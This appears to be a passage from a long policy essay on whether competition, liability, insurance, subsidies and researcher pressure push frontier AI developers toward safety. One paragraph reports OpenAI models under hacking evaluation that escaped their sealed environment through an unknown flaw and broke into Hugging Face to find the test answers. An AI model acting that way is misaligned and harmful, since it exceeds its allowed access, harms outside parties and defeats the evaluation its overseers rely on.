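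Competition was only part of the explanation. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but these results didn't show that the risk was high either. It also complained of slow government action, and pointed out that RAND, a research organisation, considers the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible" for a company to reach. Anthropic couldn't have met that standard even without rivals. GovAI also points out that if a policy punishes a company for declaring a threshold crossed, the company has a reason not to declare it.

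Critics objected to the change and to what the old policy had led people to believe. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have thought the old policy was a binding promise, that Anthropic is responsible for this impression, and that he bears much of the responsibility for the change. A commenter on the same post, on the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless.

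Researchers at GovAI began with a rather negative view but became more favourable. They already thought a real pause unlikely, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. They also note that Anthropic kept every safeguard already in place. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Any company has that freedom, and stating it gives a rival no reason to slow down.

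The sceptics can fairly count this episode as evidence, but for a narrower claim than "competition punishes safety". Anthropic says it introduced its existing protections against misuse for biological weapons on its own and at reasonable cost, and some other companies have built similar filters. These protections remain in place, but Anthropic gave up its open-ended promise, which could have delayed it for almost any length of time.

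### Does a careful firm that falls behind lose its influence?

Supporters of the race to the top can accept much of this and still defend Anthropic's decision. They can cite the co-founders' argument that a careful firm that falls behind loses its influence and leaves the decisions to people who don't care. By that argument, it is better for the firm to stay at the frontier with weaker promises.

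A rough calculation with Gan's parameters suggests that a lab that halves the share of computing power it gives to research, from 50% to 25%, finishes in about 22 months instead of 18, because its stock of chips keeps growing. If its two rivals don't slow down at all, its expected share of the prize falls from a third to about 27%. That is a real loss, but a company four months behind still has customers, researchers and strong models to study. If the lab alone adopts the 69-month pace, its expected share is about 1%. The argument is right about a pause of years but much less convincing about a delay of months. Gan chose the strength of the contest to make racing labs behave as assumed, so these figures could be well off. Still, a developer that warns of becoming irrelevant ought at least to say how long a delay it has in mind. Anthropic's history fits the case of a shorter delay, since it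 held back the first Claude for about six months and caught up.

It is also possible to influence AI development without selling the best model. Paul Christiano helped design the first scaling policies from outside the companies that adopted them. GovAI thinks that a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious, and might have pushed others to act. Nobody can know whether it would have worked. Fudenberg and Koh report that by September 2026 Dario Amodei was publicly calling for slower frontier development, with support from Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. A company that had already stopped would have visibly sacrificed something before making the same call.

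Some experimental evidence suggests that falling behind also changes how competitors behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe development brought faster progress and more money immediately, but built up a risk of up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Falling behind made participants more likely to choose the unsafe option. The risk fell on the person who took it, so the experiment leaves out the shared catastrophe central to the economic models, and the participants weren't running companies. The result still suggests that a firm that hopes to stay careful has reason to fear falling behind, apart from the influence it would lose.

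The argument from influence is flawed because it sets no limit on what a firm may give up to keep its position. A firm can justify dropping any safety practice that slows it down on the grounds that it will be able to promote safety later, but rivals copy what the leader does now. If Anthropic stays at the frontier by dropping such practices, its success gives competitors no commercial reason to adopt them.

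## The view that market pressure needs legal backing

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in a sealed environment, with their safeguards switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software around them, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper by Gregory Allen for the Washington think tank CSIS, the break-in touched no customer data. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of what the models had done and for $100 million worth of computing power for community defences. By early September OpenAI had not agreed. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, so it could not put pressure on the company by cancelling one.

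A court judgment would be harder for OpenAI to ignore. The middle position in this debate is that markets can discipline AI developers once the law makes developers pay for harm to outsiders. Investors would then want to know how likely a large judgment was, and insurers would charge for the risk or refuse to cover it. In the adoption condition, K and P would grow. D might also shrink, because a month of testing sets a developer back less if its rivals face the same liability and test as well.

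Liability can also push developers to match their competitors' safety practices. Trout notes that where a victim has to prove negligence, meaning that the developer took less than reasonable care, courts in practice compare the company's behaviour with best practice in its industry. Once most developers run a certain safety test, one that skips it is easier to sue, so the race to the top could put pressure on that developer even if it hasn't lost any customers.

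### What an insurer adds

Liability alone may not be enough, because a disaster may be years away and the managers who took the risk may have left by then. An insurance premium turns that possible loss into a yearly bill. "Regulation by insurance" is the idea that an insurer, with its own money at stake, will act much like a regulator, deciding which precautions a company needs and checking that it takes them.

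The danger of insurance is moral hazard, which Trout defines as the reduction in a company's incentive to take care when its risk passes to an insurer. Larger policies can create more of it. Insurers can counteract it through their efforts to keep the company careful or otherwise reduce losses. If those efforts outweigh the moral hazard, the company takes more care than it would have under liability, market pressure and self-interest without insurance. Trout calls this a net regulatory effect.

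Suppose a developer spends $60 million a year on preventing accidents, when $100 million would be best for society. After buying insurance, it relaxes and cuts this to $40 million. If the insurer's demands then add $35 million, the total is $75 million and the public is safer than it was before the policy. If they add only $10 million, the total is $50 million and the public would have been better off without the policy. If the developer had already been spending $100 million, the insurer could not have improved on that.

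The insurer's main tools are:

- Pricing by risk. The premium falls as the company becomes safer.
- Deductibles. The company pays the first part of any loss itself, so it still has a reason to avoid one.
- Monitoring. In one American study that Trout cites, drivers who let their insurer watch them in return for a possible discount were safer than average to begin with, and then became 30% safer still.
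- Conditions of cover. Insurers against cyberattacks often insist that staff prove their identity in two ways when they log in. An AI insurer could require protection against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page hijack a model.
- Refusal. An insurer can decline to cover a company at all, or decline to pay if the company broke the terms.

Insurers have a financial interest in reducing risk, even though risk brings them customers. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, two legal scholars whose 2012 article Trout summarises, explain that once an insurer has sold a policy, every accident it prevents saves it money. Lower risk also allows cheaper premiums, which attract customers. LawAI, a legal research institute, gives the same reasons and says that insurers don't do this out of benevolence.

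Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 against relying on insurers to make customers safer. By Trout's account, they point out that an insurer which pays to reduce a customer's risk may then lose that customer to a competitor, who can charge less because the risk has fallen. Insurers have also underpriced policies to win business, and have helped policyholders comply only on paper or hide information. A liability insurer pays for successful lawsuits rather than for harm itself, so a good lawyer can be worth as much to it as a safety engineer. FDD's *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026), a comment to the US Treasury, finds that cyber insurance underwriting falls short of policymakers' expectations.

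Research on pollution suggests that whether insurance makes companies more careful depends on the kind of risk. According to Trout, insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies less careful, while insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have made them more careful. An insurer can learn from its losses on small claims, but a huge claim could ruin it, so it investigates beforehand. This comparison draws on separate studies, and other differences between the insurance schemes may explain part of the result. Still, it suggests that insurance is most useful for rare disasters that hurt outsiders, where pressure from customers is weakest.

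### A narrow mandate for catastrophic cover

Trout wants the law to make frontier developers insure against catastrophes. Trout has an interest in this, because compulsory insurance would presumably benefit people who know how to insure AI, and Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents. However, AIUC didn't fund the research, and Trout sees little reason for governments to intervene in the market for everyday AI accidents, which AIUC and similar firms serve.

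The proposal depends on an explanation of why developers neglect catastrophic risks. In earlier work, Trout mainly blamed their inability to pay for the damage, but now thinks this matters less because the richest developers could survive a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most that private insurers would cover. Trout now gives more weight to the race for market share, in which insurers have no stake in which of their customers wins, as well as to founders' optimism and the damage that one company's disaster would do to the whole industry's reputation.

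Trout rejects a broad mandate that would require many developers and businesses that use AI to carry perhaps $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. Insurers would compete for this new market, charge whatever seemed plausible and wait for claims. They would give little attention to each of so many small policies, and would exclude catastrophes unless the law stopped them. The largest companies would use pure captives, which are insurers that a firm owns and that cover only that firm. A captive would formally satisfy the law, but no outsider would have money at risk.

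The narrow mandate would instead apply only to the few developers at the frontier and only to named catastrophic risks, with cover of about $2 billion or more. The insurer couldn't exclude critical infrastructure failure or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. It would need a high financial strength rating, and pure captives wouldn't qualify.

No insurer sells such a policy today. Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that a few might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for 6–10% of that sum, and that the market would probably fail much above $500 million. Trout therefore argues that governments should encourage the developers to set up a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. If the developers don't, Trout thinks the government should force insurance companies to form a joint underwriting association, which pools their money to cover a risk that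 none of them wants alone. Trout prefers the mutual, which would return any surplus to its members and could borrow their engineers. It could also pay for safety research that no single developer would fund because its rivals would share the benefit.

The insurer might also have to search systematically for new threats. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* suggests modelling this on the US terrorism insurance programme, whose yearly data request combines a kind of war-gaming with underwriting.

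Suppose a lagging developer pays $200 million a year, 10% of the limit, for a $2 billion policy, and the insurer offers a 25% discount for better safety practices. The $50 million saved would pay for a lot of testing, but a developer that expects the resulting delay to cost $500 million would rather pay the full premium. Refusing cover puts much more pressure on a developer if the law bars companies from building frontier models without insurance, because the insurer can then stop the developer by turning it away. The insurer's conditions become very hard to ignore, mostly because of the legal requirement and only a little because of the price.

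It isn't clear that the insurer would be willing to refuse cover. Trout calls a halt to AI development for lack of insurance a "pyrrhic victory", and an association that exists to make cover available can hardly turn applicants away. A mutual's weakness is that the lagging developer would have a vote on its own conditions. Its rivals would have good reason to be strict, since they would be paying for its disasters, but they might also use the rules to burden a competitor. The largest developers would probably oppose losing their captive insurers, smaller ones would fear the premiums, and insurance companies would resist a compulsory pool.

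### Making rivals share the bill

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if a catastrophe's damages exceed what the responsible developer can pay, the other frontier developers should cover the rest in proportion to their own riskiness. If a catastrophe caused $60 billion of damage and the responsible developer could pay only $20 billion, a rival with a quarter of the other developers' combined risk would owe $10 billion.

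The purpose is to make developers watch each other. They might agree on safety practices and audits, share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour, or form a mutual insurer that gives better cover to members that take more care. Friedman limits moral hazard by requiring the responsible company to use up its own money first. The law could set a lower threshold if the company's collapse would make things worse, for instance by handing its staff and models to a less scrupulous owner.

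A lagging developer would face pressure from rivals that understand its technology and can't easily be fooled. But Friedman leaves the companies to negotiate these agreements, so the lagging developer could refuse to join. The suggested measures of risk also reward care poorly, since they include computing power, parameter count and AI revenue, which all measure size. A large developer with excellent safeguards could owe more than a small reckless one, which would give it a strong reason to oppose the scheme.

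Trout doubts that making companies pay only after a disaster is enough. From 1975, American nuclear operators had to cover one another's largest losses, but they set up a mutual insurer and an effective self-regulatory body only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

### Paying developers to be careful

Governments could also reward safety. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, proposes a tax credit for safety research modelled on the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encouraged drug companies to work on rare diseases. Like those companies, AI developers already have money, so the credit is meant to change where they assign their next team of engineers or cluster of chips. Arbel gives the example of OpenAI, which promised 20% of its existing computing power to a safety team and then gave it 1–2%.

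Customers would also get a credit, perhaps 10% off the cost of using AI systems with a safety certificate. This would give even customers who don't care about strangers a reason to buy the safer product. Certified developers would have priority for government contracts and access to government data for safety research, and a few would receive a presidential medal. The research credit lowers C in the adoption condition, while the customer credit and the contracts raise S. These incentives would also affect foreign developers that sell in the United States.

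However, a lagging developer doesn't have to take the money. It would get certified if the extra sales were worth more than the cost and the delay, and Arbel accepts that incentives alone may not bring every company up to a high standard. But incentives could still establish best practices that courts later treat as reasonable care, which would make a company that turned down the reward easier to sue.

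Safety research is also hard to distinguish from ordinary product improvement. Arbel answers that developers already have every incentive to invest in more capable models and wouldn't devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy. But they could relabel work they were already doing as safety research, so the proposal also needs audits. Arbel expects industry to resist a subsidy less than it would mandates, since the subsidy is voluntary. Opposition is more likely to come from people who object to giving public money to some of the world's richest companies.

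### Building a market for AI insurance

CSIS starts from a different worry, that American businesses will stop adopting AI if they can't insure it. Its four proposals are mainly about giving insurers the information they lack:

- A federal database of AI incidents, with voluntary, anonymous reports of routine failures and compulsory reports of severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure.
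- A working group of federal and state officials to limit how broadly insurers exclude AI, and to make them state whether each kind of policy covers it.
- A government backstop for catastrophes, which Congress would prepare now and introduce in stages. Private insurance would pay first, then a pool that the industry funds after the event, then the government.
- Licensed independent verification organisations, which would check AI systems against standards that an insurer could use.

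Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the idea of these verification organisations, funded the paper. A July 2026 report, whose authors included staff of AIUC, Anthropic and OpenAI, suggested the sums for the backstop: about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions.

Most of this would affect a lagging developer only through its customers. If verified systems were cheaper to insure, a hospital or bank might choose one over an unverified rival, but neither the insurer nor the customer would have much reason to look for dangers to other people. Connecticut's pilot scheme, which starts in July 2027, is voluntary. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would require verification even if a developer's customers didn't ask for it. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire a licensed verifier within a year and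 every six months after that, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2007–08 financial crisis. CSIS replies that a public licence and rules against holding shares in the companies under review would keep verifiers honest, but verifiers would still want to be hired again. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think fears about uninsurable AI are exaggerated and expect an insurance market to grow without much help.

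A bill in Ohio would give a developer with a verified system a presumption against liability for the kinds of harm the verifier had checked. A victim could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or concealment. This would give developers a strong reason to seek verification, but it would also weaken the threat of lawsuits, which is supposed to make their insurers and investors care about safety.

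### Weak claims, lobbying and lost expertise

All the proposals that work through liability depend on victims being able to win in court. Friedman concedes that shared liability "loses its bite" if courts rarely hold developers liable. Trout accepts that insurance, too, works poorly for the diffuse, delayed and hard-to-trace harms that markets already neglect. Even paying customers have limited claims. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms cap most of its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. The European Union proposed an AI Liability Directive that might have made claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

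Trout favours strict liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, so that victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. This would also improve the insurer's incentives. If courts instead judge developers by industry practice, a single insurer for the whole industry can save money by keeping that practice undemanding. It would still want developers that fall behind to reach the ordinary standard, but it would have little interest in research that raised the standard for everyone. The mandate therefore works best alongside a separate liability law, which developers would probably fight just as hard.

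Insurers might lobby against wider liability because they would have to pay for it. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people lobby on the other side, and that a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary insurers, but a mutual insurer would belong to the AI developers, who would have the same reason to limit liability and a new organisation to help them do it.

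Private rules could also crowd out public ones if legislators decide that insurers are already handling the problem. Trout takes this risk seriously and leaves a full answer to later work, but argues that private and public rules can support each other. Insurers sometimes test a safety measure and then lobby to make it compulsory, as American car insurers did with airbags. In the nuclear industry, self-policing has depended on a federal regulator that can revoke a plant's licence. An AI mutual would need backing from a similar regulator, with enough expertise of its own to tell when the mutual was being too lenient. The government will find it hard to build that expertise if it has left safety regulation to the mutual.

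## Do researchers choose safer employers?

A frontier developer can't easily replace its best researchers. If many of them would rather work for a careful company, a careless one has to pay more for the same people or hire less able ones. Economists call this extra pay, which is W in the adoption condition, a compensating wage differential. Higher pay for night shifts is another example.

W depends on the preferences of the last researcher the careless developer needs to hire, not on those of the average researcher. Suppose the developer needs 300 researchers and can choose from 1,000 who are equally able. If 400 of them don't mind how careful their employer is, the developer can hire from that group and pay nothing extra, even though the other 600 would prefer a more careful employer.

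Now suppose only 200 don't mind, and the next 100 want extra pay, spread evenly from nothing to $200,000 a year. A developer that pays everyone the same has to offer all 300 an extra $200,000, which costs $60 million a year. If it can negotiate with each person separately, it pays extra only to the 100 who ask for it, which costs about $10 million a year. Even $60 million is less than the $170 million that a month of testing cost, including the delay, in the earlier example with a close rival.

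Pressure from researchers is strongest where skills are scarce and most of the people who have them care about safety. If only a dozen people can run the largest training jobs and ten of them refuse to join, a developer may lose months however much it pays the other two. The pressure fails where enough equally able people don't care about safety, and individual bargaining also weakens it. Such bargaining is common at the top of the market. OODA Loop reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, often made personal offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the summer of 2025.

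The direct test would be to compare the pay that similar researchers accept from careful and careless developers. Data on who moves where are cruder, because they don't show how much extra pay it would have taken to change someone's choice.

### Where researchers go

The best-known figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and uses its hiring data to help the companies it funds recruit. The figures are based on public LinkedIn profiles, which people fill in themselves. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio for Google DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. SignalFire (2026) doesn't update these figures.

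More recently, Zeki Data, a British company, used public information compiled in August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Nolan (2026) published the results in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff still employed two years after joining | 80% | 67% | 78% | 64% (whole company) | SignalFire |
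| Engineers hired for each one lost, summer 2025 | 2.68 | 2.18 | 1.17 (all of Google) | 2.07 | OODA Loop |
| Researchers and advanced engineers hired for each one lost, 2025 | 22 | 5.7 | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 3 | Nolan |

Anthropic leads on every measure, but its retention rate is only two percentage points higher than DeepMind's. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, Anthropic's 80% retention rate covers people it hired between 2021 and early 2023, when it was a small company. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cautions that the startups' small size and short histories make their retention hard to assess. Retention also depends on how hard it is to leave. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic's rivals were using very high pay and strict noncompete clauses, which stop people from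 moving directly to a competitor.

The hiring ratios are no more reliable. Anthropic's is 2.68 in one data set and 22 in another, which suggests that the ratio depends heavily on whom the analysts count. A fast-growing company will also have a high ratio even if its staff quit at an ordinary rate. Zeki estimates that the relevant workforce has grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. If those rates held in 2025, Anthropic lost about 7 people for every 100 it had at the start of the year, and OpenAI about 21. This rough calculation reduces Anthropic's advantage from nearly fourfold to threefold, which is still large.

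The most useful comparison would be with xAI, which failed the Future of Life Institute's safety index. SignalFire left xAI out because the company hadn't existed for the whole period, and Nolan gives no figure for it. The published comparisons are therefore mostly between developers that all do at least some serious safety work.

### Other reasons to join Anthropic

SignalFire attributes Anthropic's success to researchers' autonomy, flexible work, a culture of intellectual debate and the popularity of Claude among programmers, and doesn't mention safety. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people left DeepMind because of cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. They didn't cite safety either. Five people are a small sample,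 and SignalFire was guessing at motives from career histories. Still, if safety were the main attraction, someone would probably have mentioned it.

Equity is the hardest rival explanation to rule out. In February 2026 Anthropic was reportedly in talks to raise money at a valuation of around $350 billion, according to Northeast Herald's *'World in peril'*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that by September the company was aiming for a stock market listing that could value it at close to $2 trillion. An employee with $20 million of shares at the first valuation would have about $114 million at the second, ignoring dilution, so someone who cared only about money could easily have chosen Anthropic and stayed there.

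A shortage of computing power can't explain many of the departures from DeepMind, which has access to Google's chips. Some researchers probably left because they wanted more freedom in their research. Zeki's analysts point out that DeepMind's losses coincided with tighter rules on publishing, including a six-month embargo on some papers, and one former engineer complained that people who had joined a research lab were suddenly building products for Google.

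Two of DeepMind's most famous researchers left for different rivals within days of each other in June 2026, which makes their moves a useful test. Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Google's Gemini models, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic, and two AlphaFold colleagues soon followed him. Neither Shazeer nor Jumper has publicly said why he left. Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, doubts that money was the reason, since both were already very well paid. Kahn, who has interviewed Jumper many times, suspects that Jumper saw a better scientific opportunity at Anthropic, which plans to do more in biology.

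Shazeer first left Google in 2021 because it was slow to turn an early chatbot into a product, and he is thought to have written an anonymous memo that called the company too bureaucratic and too averse to risk. Current and former DeepMind staff still make the same complaint. For researchers like these, a developer that delays a launch for more testing becomes a worse place to work, and W is negative.

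Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Anthropic was the most common destination. A preference for safety may have drawn some people there, but others joined companies that emphasize safety much less.

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause. If researchers followed safety policies closely, this should have hurt its recruitment. Anthropic still ranked first in Zeki's figures, and about half of the year they cover came after the change. This is another rough check, though, because the figures aren't broken down by month and a researcher might reasonably think Anthropic was still the most careful employer available.

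Surveys about the dangers of AI don't show whether researchers choose safer employers either. Nolan notes that in a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. The respondents still worked in the field. To estimate W, a survey would have to offer researchers a choice between two jobs that differed in both pay and safety record, and measure how much pay they would give up for the safer one.

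### What Meta's money bought

In 2025 Meta was behind its rivals and tried to hire a new research team with high pay. The title of Fortune's *What makes people say no to a $100 million job offer?* (2025) suggests that offers reached $100 million and that some people refused them. Dario Amodei declined to match Meta's pay, saying that doing so would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Zuckerberg hadn't approached. According to OODA Loop, he said that employees were staying anyway.

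The refusals of Meta's offers are the best evidence that some researchers will give up a great deal of money to stay where they are, but they don't show that safety was the reason. Anthropic's researchers also chose shares that later rose enormously over Meta's cash, and they may have liked their colleagues or preferred working on a better model. If mission did matter, it mattered most at Anthropic, which had selected its staff for caring about it.

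Meta still hired three people for each one who left in 2025. That ratio was lower than OpenAI's, but it doesn't suggest a boycott. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* explains Meta's continuing appeal partly by its "outsized AI compensation packages". Google began giving key researchers stock that vests (becomes theirs to keep) sooner, to stop Meta from luring them away.

Meta's high offers may have included a compensating differential, since a company with a weak reputation for safety should have to pay more. But Meta also had a weak model and was in a hurry, which would raise its offers too, so it is unclear how much of the extra pay was due to safety. Meta could afford that part, whatever its size. For a developer this rich, W would have to be huge before changing its safety practices became cheaper than raising its offers.

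### Resigning over safety

People who resign in protest show that they are willing to give something up, and they tell the public something about their employer. Jan Leike, who co-led the safety team that OpenAI left short of computing power, resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike soon joined Anthropic, so he gave up his position but could continue the same kind of work.

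Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI a month earlier, took a larger financial risk. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and expected to lose vested shares worth about $1.7 million as a result. After press reports about these agreements caused an outcry, OpenAI stopped using them and said it wouldn't cancel anyone's vested shares. This made it easier for people who left later to speak, but it didn't change how OpenAI tested its models.

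Neither of the next two prominent resignations changed the employer's course. Mrinank Sharma, the head of safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, and later that month the company dropped its commitment to pause. In March Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the company's agreement with the Pentagon, which OpenAI kept.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 got far more attention than Leike's. Coxon, who trained models and had previously worked at OpenAI, wrote in a post that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post had 169 million views within five days, compared with 6 million for Leike's, according to the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two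 months before any of his shares there would have vested. He kept his shares in OpenAI. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared it would under pressure.

Four days later, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators permanent access like that of its own risk staff, with the right to publish their findings. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports both events without saying that one caused the other. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, explains the new policy by saying that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, adds that Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflicted. Four days is very little time to devise such a programme, so Coxon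 probably affected the timing and publicity more than the decision.

Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon, who had resigned over the AI race, "much more than I disagree with him". Paddo replies that this agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That is too harsh, because giving outside evaluators real access is a demanding safety practice, and Anthropic announced in October that six people from the evaluation group METR had received such access. But this practice is compatible with staying in the race. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei's essay says that slowing down "does not mean halting model training".

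Coxon's case also fits the wage argument badly. That argument works only if people leave careless developers for careful ones, but he left the developer with the best reputation because he thought neither of his employers was acting responsibly. Public resignations like his hurt a company in proportion to what it has promised. They do less damage to a lagging developer that never claimed to put safety first, and fewer of its employees would be shocked to learn that safety doesn't come first there.

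### Who stays behind

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when an organisation gets worse, the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, and the organisation loses the complaints that might have improved it. Suppose 30 people in a team of 100 would object if their managers skipped a safety test. If ten of those 30 resign and only one of their ten replacements would object, the number of objectors falls to 21. Worried researchers may also stop applying, which would lower the number further.

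Coxon's departure from Anthropic gave colleagues an occasion to say in public what they already believed. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he had called on other staff to rethink their work. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

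But the worried employees stayed, and worry doesn't automatically put pressure on a company. Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. An employee who shares that fear can think the work is terribly dangerous and still want Anthropic to do it quickly. Employees' shares also give them a financial reason not to slow the work down. Coxon said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

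Coxon thought that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". This is one person's impression, but it would fit with the most worried people having left in 2024. OpenAI's fast growth could also explain it, since most of its researchers arrived later. Paddo reports that after Coxon resigned, two of OpenAI's safety staff publicly supported slowing down, so by no means all of the worried staff had left.

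Researchers' preference for safer employers probably has the strongest effect on the developers that lag furthest on safety, because worried researchers avoid them from the start. When a worried researcher joins one and then leaves for Anthropic, the lagging developer has to pay for a replacement and loses someone who might have objected from inside. If replacements are easy to find, the developer may become less careful.

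## What employees can achieve by acting together

A researcher who resigns in protest gives up their leverage, because the company has nothing more to lose from them. Hirschman calls resigning "exit" and complaining from inside "voice." A company can ignore complaints that have no consequences, but employees who threaten to leave give it a reason to listen. They keep their leverage as long as the threat stands, and if the company gives way, nobody has to leave.

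One person's threat to leave is usually too small to matter. In the earlier example, a month of extra testing costs a developer $170 million because a rival is close behind. If replacing one researcher costs $3 million, the developer will let the researcher leave rather than do the testing. But if 100 researchers threaten to leave together, and losing them would delay the next model by two months at $150 million a month, the developer stands to lose $300 million. It should then agree to the testing if it thinks there is more than a 57% chance that they would leave. If it puts the chance at 40%, the expected loss is $120 million, which is less than the testing costs, so a developer that cares only about profit will refuse.

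### What makes a threat credible

A threat is more credible when it comes from many employees whom the company can't replace. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that Google DeepMind is so worried about losing scarce researchers that it hasn't had layoffs in years.

The demand also has to be specific. If employees say they will leave unless their employer "takes safety seriously", they will disagree about when to go, and an announcement may satisfy half of them. A demand that outside testers finish their work before a particular launch is much harder to evade. However, managers can look for ways to follow a demand's precise wording while defeating its purpose.

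Employees also need protection from reprisal, because others may not sign if the company can fire the first people who do. Large numbers, anonymity and having another job to go to all provide some protection.

### OpenAI's staff defeat its board

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and the directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

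The OpenAI employees' letter is the clearest demonstration so far of how powerful an AI company's staff can be, and they used that power against the board, which was supposed to restrain the company. The board hadn't accused Altman of a particular safety failure, so signing the letter didn't mean opposing safety. But many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and his dismissal put that deal at risk. Acting together gives employees more power to get whatever they want, and those with valuable shares may want the company to go faster.

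Far fewer people got OpenAI to back down over its exit agreements in 2024, after Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign one. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), the signers complained that confidentiality agreements still silenced them, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

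### Google's staff, from petition to union

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under a contract called Project Maven. Thousands of employees petitioned against it, several resigned, and Google gave up the contract, as Nolan (2026) recalls in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. Google also promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. Executives had told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million, so Google lost little revenue by giving it up. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that employees' leverage has always come from making controversial projects so costly "that they are not worth it".

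The victory didn't last. Maven continued without Google, and according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, the US military has reportedly used it for targeting in the Iran war. Google removed its weapons pledge from its website in February 2025. Employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had by then weakened their position. The 2018 petitioners had no lasting organisation that could hold Google to its pledge.

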